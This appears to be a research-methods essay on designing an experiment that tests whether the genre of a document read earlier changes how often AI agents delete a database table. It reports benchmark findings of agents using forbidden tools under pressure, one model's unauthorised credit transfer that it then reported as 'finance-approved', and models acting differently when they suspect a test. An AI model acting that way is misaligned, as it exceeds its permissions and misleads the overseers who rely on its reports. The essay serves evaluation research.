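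People who don't know the purpose of the study then read one version each and say whether the engineer had permission, whether there was a backup and whether the deletion was a mistake. If the answers differ between versions, the writer has to revise the versions. The readers also pick the genre from a list. If many of them mistake a thriller for an incident report, a null result might only mean that the thriller was badly written. The agents should not do this check during the task, because a question about genre would draw their attention to it.

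### A routine task with a safe option that works

The agent has the same job and the same two tools as before. If it messages the database's owner, the owner replies after a few steps and names some old log files that the agent may remove. The agent can therefore finish the job without deleting the table if it waits for the reply.

Existing benchmarks show why it matters whether the safe option works. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) has 5,874 tasks in which an agent has a safe tool and a forbidden one that would do the same job. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent then receives increasingly urgent messages. Before these messages, the 12 models tested used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of tasks on average, ranging from 2.2% for OpenAI's o3 to 57.8% for Qwen 3 8B. With the messages, the average rose to 46.9%.

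These rates describe agents that cannot finish the job safely, because the forbidden tool is the only one that works. The urgent messages don't test genre either, because they change facts such as the deadline and the money at stake as well as the tone.

In the seven command-line tasks of *Instrumental Choices*, the official route usually works, and agents took the tempting shortcut in only 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Blocking the official route raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Adding a threat to the model's existence to the prompt lowered the rate by 0.5 percentage points. To detect a subtle effect of wording, an experimenter therefore needs to make sure the official route works equally well in every condition.

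Tool names need the same care. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless name, o4-mini's use of it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the tool's function and the warnings about it stayed the same. In one case, they changed "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode". This is strong evidence that wording can affect a risky tool call. But a tool's name is part of the option itself, like the "best seller" label in an online shop, so the result does not show that the style of a page read earlier has a similar effect.

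A baseline of about 5% suits the study well because it leaves plenty of room for an increase. Some models may never take the risk. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, for example, each took no shortcuts in 168 runs of *Instrumental Choices*. Making the task more tempting might get such models to take it, but can also create a false effect.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a problem called circular analysis. The first versions of the paper's tests typically produced no misbehaviour. Suppose the outage task starts the same way, and experimenters keep adjusting it with the thriller in place until agents delete the table fairly often. Some of the adjustments will have worked only by luck in that exact setting, so the rate will probably fall when the experimenters swap in the incident report, even if genre makes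 no difference.

Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing each adjustment on randomly chosen models and combinations of conditions. A genre study should also test its adjustments on fact sheets that are not used in the main experiment.

### Scoring what the agent did

A program can check the log of tool calls for a command to delete the table. The agent's own account is not a safe substitute. In one run of *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3 Flash moved credits without authorisation and then reported a "finance-approved credit transfer".

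Some cases need judgement, such as when the agent empties the table without deleting it or moves it to another disk. The judge, whether a person or a model, should see only the tool calls and the state of the server, with any words quoted from the page removed. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 35 workplace scenarios, GPT-5 mini reads the complete interaction and scores it for misalignment. In a genre study, a judge that read the complete interaction would also read the thriller, and might rate the same action as more reckless because it followed a tense story.

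Asking the agent what it would do takes much less work than running the task, but the answers can be badly wrong. The models in *PropensityBench*, when asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, answered "no" more than 99% of the time on average. Under pressure, they used it in 10.5% to 79.0% of tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite similar evidence that models which refuse a harmful request in chat often carry it out when run as agents.

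Measuring the probability that a model assigns to each action has a similar weakness. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested a model that picks from a fixed list of actions and reports a probability for each. Malicious text raised the probability of the attacker's action by 0.043 on average, but the model chose that action in only 1.8% of cases. A model that always takes its most probable action changes its choice only when another action becomes more probable. Probabilities can help explain a result, but the main outcome should be whether the model carries out the deletion.

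### How long the effect lasts

To measure how long any effect of genre lasts, the experimenter varies the number of routine steps between reading the page and finding the large table. In one version, the agent finds the table on its next tool call. In others, it first checks five or twenty log files, which are the same for every genre.

Each distance needs its own neutral condition, because twenty log files also lengthen the context and might change the deletion rate by themselves. The effect of genre at each distance is the gap in deletion rate between the thriller and neutral conditions. If the gap is 3 points right after reading and zero after twenty steps, the effect has faded.

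*PropensityBench* gives some reason to expect a rapid decline. For Qwen 3 8B and GPT-4o, over 90% of the forbidden tool calls came immediately after a pressure message. But those messages concerned the agent's own task, and a story about someone else's outage might work differently.

Testing whether an effect fades with distance takes more runs than testing whether it exists. The test compares the gaps at two distances, and each gap has its own random error. Detecting a 3-point difference between them therefore takes about twice as many runs at each distance as detecting a single 3-point gap, or about four times as many in total.

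### Why the number of documents matters more than the number of runs

Suppose agents delete the table in 5% of runs after the incident report, and the experimenters want to detect a rise to 8% after the thriller. They want 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a rise of this size if it exists, with the usual 5% significance level. If every run were independent, the number of runs needed per genre would be

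> n = (1.960 + 1.282)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03² ≈ 1,414

The 1.960 comes from the significance level and the 1.282 from the power. The second bracket measures how much the outcomes vary from run to run, and 0.03 is the difference to detect. Because the formula divides by the square of that difference, small effects take many runs to detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 10,900 runs per genre.

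Runs that share a document are not independent. One thriller may happen to contain a phrase that makes deletion sound routine, and this would affect every run that uses it. The within-document correlation is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between documents of the same genre. If it is 0.05 and each document gets 20 runs, the required number grows by a factor of

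> 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

That makes about 2,757 runs per genre, or 138 documents with 20 runs each. With a correlation of 0.05 and an average deletion rate of 5%, the rates for individual documents have a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points. Even if genre had no effect, the gap between one randomly chosen thriller and one randomly chosen report would have a standard deviation of about 6.9 points, more than twice the effect the study is designed to detect.

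More runs on the same two pages would measure the gap between them very precisely, but they would not show whether it came from genre or from something peculiar to one page. By the same formula, 10,000 runs on one thriller provide as much information about thrillers in general as this many independent runs:

> 10,000 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.05) ≈ 20

The table shows how the experimenters could trade documents for runs.

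| Runs per document | Documents per genre | Runs per genre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,414 | 1,414 |
| 5 | 340 | 1,697 |
| 20 | 138 | 2,757 |
| 100 | 85 | 8,413 |

With fewer than 71 documents per genre, no number of runs would be enough. The correlation of 0.05 is only an assumption, so a pilot study should estimate it first. If it were 0.10, the study would need 206 documents per genre at 20 runs each.

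The analysis should also treat documents as the unit. For each of the 138 fact sheets, the experimenter can subtract the deletion rate after the incident report from the rate after the thriller, then test whether the average difference is zero. Because both versions describe the same outage, subtracting removes variation due to the facts, which usually makes the test more sensitive than the calculation above assumes.

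Tasks and models raise the same problem. In *Instrumental Choices*, three of the seven tasks produced 84.9% of the shortcuts, and two of the ten models, both Gemini, produced 66.3%. The gap between the Gemini models and the others was 14.8 points. Treating all the runs as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 10.7 to 18.9 points. *Instrumental Choices* instead resampled whole tasks to account for the clustering, and got an interval of 5.2 to 26.6. A genre study that used only the full disk could not estimate this uncertainty, so it also needs other routine jobs, such as closing old accounts or cancelling duplicate orders.

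The experiment would have six conditions (four genres, the neutral text and no document). This would require about 16,500 runs per model, or about 165,000 for ten models. That is large but not unrealistic, since Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

### Choosing one main test in advance

A study of this size offers many chances to find something by accident. Suppose the experimenters compare each genre with the neutral text, separately for every model, on three outcomes: whether the agent deletes the table, whether it messages the owner, and how many checks it makes first. That gives

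> 10 models × 4 genres × 3 outcomes = 120 tests

At the 5% level, about six of the 120 tests will be significant even if genre affects nothing. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.8%. The six might include a finding that thrillers make one model take more risks and another that confessions make a different model skip its checks. Both would be easy to explain afterwards, and publication bias would favour them over the 114 non-significant results.

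One solution is to require stronger evidence from each test. Dividing 5% by 120 gives a threshold of about 0.0004, which raises the number of independent runs needed per genre from 1,414 to about 3,100. Naming one main test in advance takes fewer runs. This could be the difference in deletions between thriller and incident report, averaged over all ten models. The other comparisons can still appear in the paper, labelled as exploratory.

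Averaging over models could hide opposite effects. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 factors, including whether the agent's environment contained a lot of material irrelevant to the misbehaviour. More irrelevant material increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's, while Google's hardly changed and OpenAI's gave mixed results. The plan for a genre study should therefore include a second test of whether the effect differs between models.

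A preregistration for this study would contain the documents, prompts and tool descriptions, the exact model versions, the number of runs, and the command patterns that count as a deletion. It would also include rules for unclear cases, and might exclude runs that crash before the agent reaches the table. But excluding runs in which the agent never opened the page could bias the results, because a dramatic title could affect whether the agent opens it. The search tool can avoid this problem by returning the full text.

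The experimenters should run all the conditions in random order over the same period. A developer may update a model halfway through, and if all the thriller runs came last, the update would look like a genre effect.

### The smallest effect of interest and how to support a null result

The preregistration also has to state the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If a company's agents do this kind of job 10,000 times a year, a rise of 3 percentage points means 300 more deleted tables a year. A company with good backups might tolerate that, while a hospital might want to rule out a rise of even half a point.

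Wu and Lim set such a threshold before testing whether introducing malicious text as related material helps an attacker. Their smallest effect of interest was a change of 0.02 in the probability of the attacker's action. The changes they observed were statistically distinguishable from zero but no larger than 0.003, far below their threshold.

The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. In the earlier invented result, the agent made 14 deletions in 200 runs after the incident report and 24 in 200 after the thriller. Even if every run is independent, the p-value is about 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point difference runs from about −1 to +11 points. The result is therefore compatible both with no effect and with the thriller more than doubling the deletion rate.

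Equivalence testing can provide evidence for a null result. The experimenters set limits at the smallest effect of interest, here −3 and +3 points. They then run two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out an effect of −3 or lower and the other to rule out an effect of +3 or higher. If both succeed, the study supports the conclusion that any average effect is smaller than 3 points in either direction. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the limits.

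Suppose deletion rates in the planned study are 5.0% after the report and 5.6% after the thriller. With 2,757 runs per genre and the assumed correlation, the 90% interval for the difference is about −0.8 to +2.0 points, which is narrow enough to establish equivalence. With only 200 independent runs per genre, the interval would be about −3.1 to +4.3 points, which is too wide. If the true rate is 5% in both genres, a 90% chance of establishing equivalence requires about 1,142 independent runs per genre, or 2,228 with 20 runs per document. The planned study exceeds both numbers, so it is large enough to support either answer.

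### When a stable average hides changed decisions

An equivalence test of the average would miss changes that cancel out across tasks. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found that irrelevant text affects exam answers in a similar way. They compared accuracy with and without about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question.

GPT-4.1's average accuracy on the exam MMLU-Pro did not change, but its accuracy on a single question typically moved 4.3 points up or down, and its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 19.7 points. On the science exam GPQA, Mistral-Large-3's accuracy fell by 3 points on average and by 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth. Random web pages also changed GPT-5.4's answers, so the effect isn't limited to nonsense words. Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4.1's loss on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions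 from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues corrected these figures for random variation between repeated runs, which picking out the worst tenth of questions afterwards would exaggerate. They drew repeated samples from the runs without added text to estimate how much change random variation alone would produce, then subtracted it. As a check, they also used one set of runs to identify the worst-affected questions and a separate set to measure the loss.

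A genre study needs a stricter comparison than this, because almost any change to the text seems to flip some answers. Even ten tokens of nonsense had a measurable effect. So the experimenter should write two incident reports of each outage that differ only in wording, and measure how much the results on individual tasks differ between them. Only larger differences between genres would be evidence about genre's effect.

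This part of the study also needs more runs per task. When deletions occur in 5% of runs, 20 runs of a task produce one deletion on average, which is too few to show whether the deletion rate for that task has changed. A few dozen tasks with several hundred runs each, spread over many documents, would work better.

The affected questions differed between models, and on MMLU-Pro the changes had an average correlation of 0.00 across pairs of models. Developers therefore can't assume that a task that is safe for one agent is safe for another. However, Zhang and colleagues measured correct answers to exam questions, and nobody has shown that risky tool calls follow the same pattern.

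### Does the agent think it is in a test?

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is a rival explanation for any genre effect. A thriller is out of place on a company wiki, and researchers have shown models many dramatic stories. An agent that reads one might suspect a test and behave more carefully, even if suspense itself doesn't change its willingness to take risks.

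Evidence from one model's internal representations makes this plausible. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Anthropic found representations of "fake or suspicious content" were active when the model read emails designed to provoke blackmail. Suppressing these and related representations made the model mention tests much less and, in some cases, misbehave more. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, lists representations of fictional content among those that grew stronger during the model's alignment training. A thriller could well activate them. Incidental formatting may also have a slight effect. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the most capable models behaved slightly differently when the prompt used a "scratchpad reasoning" label that is common in published alignment tests.

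It is less clear how much suspecting a test changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that inserting remarks about a test into the reasoning of open models had little effect on their answers, but that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on one safety benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also concludes that recognising a test and behaving differently are only weakly linked, although it examined the change in behaviour closely in just one model.

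In robot-control tasks, *SayDo* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it safer, or the more obviously dangerous tasks may have prompted both suspicion and care. Suspicion can also lead a model to take the risk. In one run, the model noted that refusing might be the right response, guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

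#### Measuring suspicion

Reading the agent's notes for remarks about tests is easy but unreliable, because an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

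Donnelly and colleagues tried to find a better measure by training a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested. None of the existing methods they tested for reading a model's activations could reliably predict the symbol. The symbol also isn't reliable enough to use in a study of agents. When the prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation, § appeared in 94.3% of answers to one set of harmful requests, but in only 6.3% and 0.4% of runs on two agent benchmarks.

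A genre study therefore has to rely on imperfect measures, such as copying the session after the agent has acted and asking the copy whether the situation was a test. The question may itself create suspicion, but it would do so after every genre, so a difference between genres would still be informative. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of the institute's own staff working with Claude Code as a reference point, which helps separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment. For open models in simulated workplace dramas, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that an implausible task mattered more than an unrealistic setting, which is another reason to choose a routine job such as freeing disk space.

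#### Separating suspicion from style

The thriller might change the deletion rate because it is out of place on a company wiki. To test this, researchers can add a document that describes the same outage as a recipe or a nursery rhyme, which would be just as out of place but not suspenseful. If that document changed the deletion rate as much as the thriller did, suspense would be an unlikely explanation.

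The experimenter could also tell half of the agents in every condition that they are being tested. If the thriller works by making agents suspect a test, it should have less effect on those who already know they are in one. This check fails if the announcement stops nearly all deletions, because deletions would then be rare in every condition, whether or not the thriller works through suspicion.

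A genre effect could be real even if it comes from the agent suspecting a test, because a thriller might also raise that suspicion during real work and make the agent more careful there. But a laboratory task usually contains other signs of a test, such as invented names and a suspiciously convenient table, and the thriller may make the agent suspect a test only in combination with them. In that case, a study could find that thrillers make agents safer, while the same thriller on a real company's wiki has no effect or makes deletion more likely. To find out, the experimenter could add the documents to copies of real sessions, with the dangerous tools disconnected, and check whether the difference between genres stays the same.
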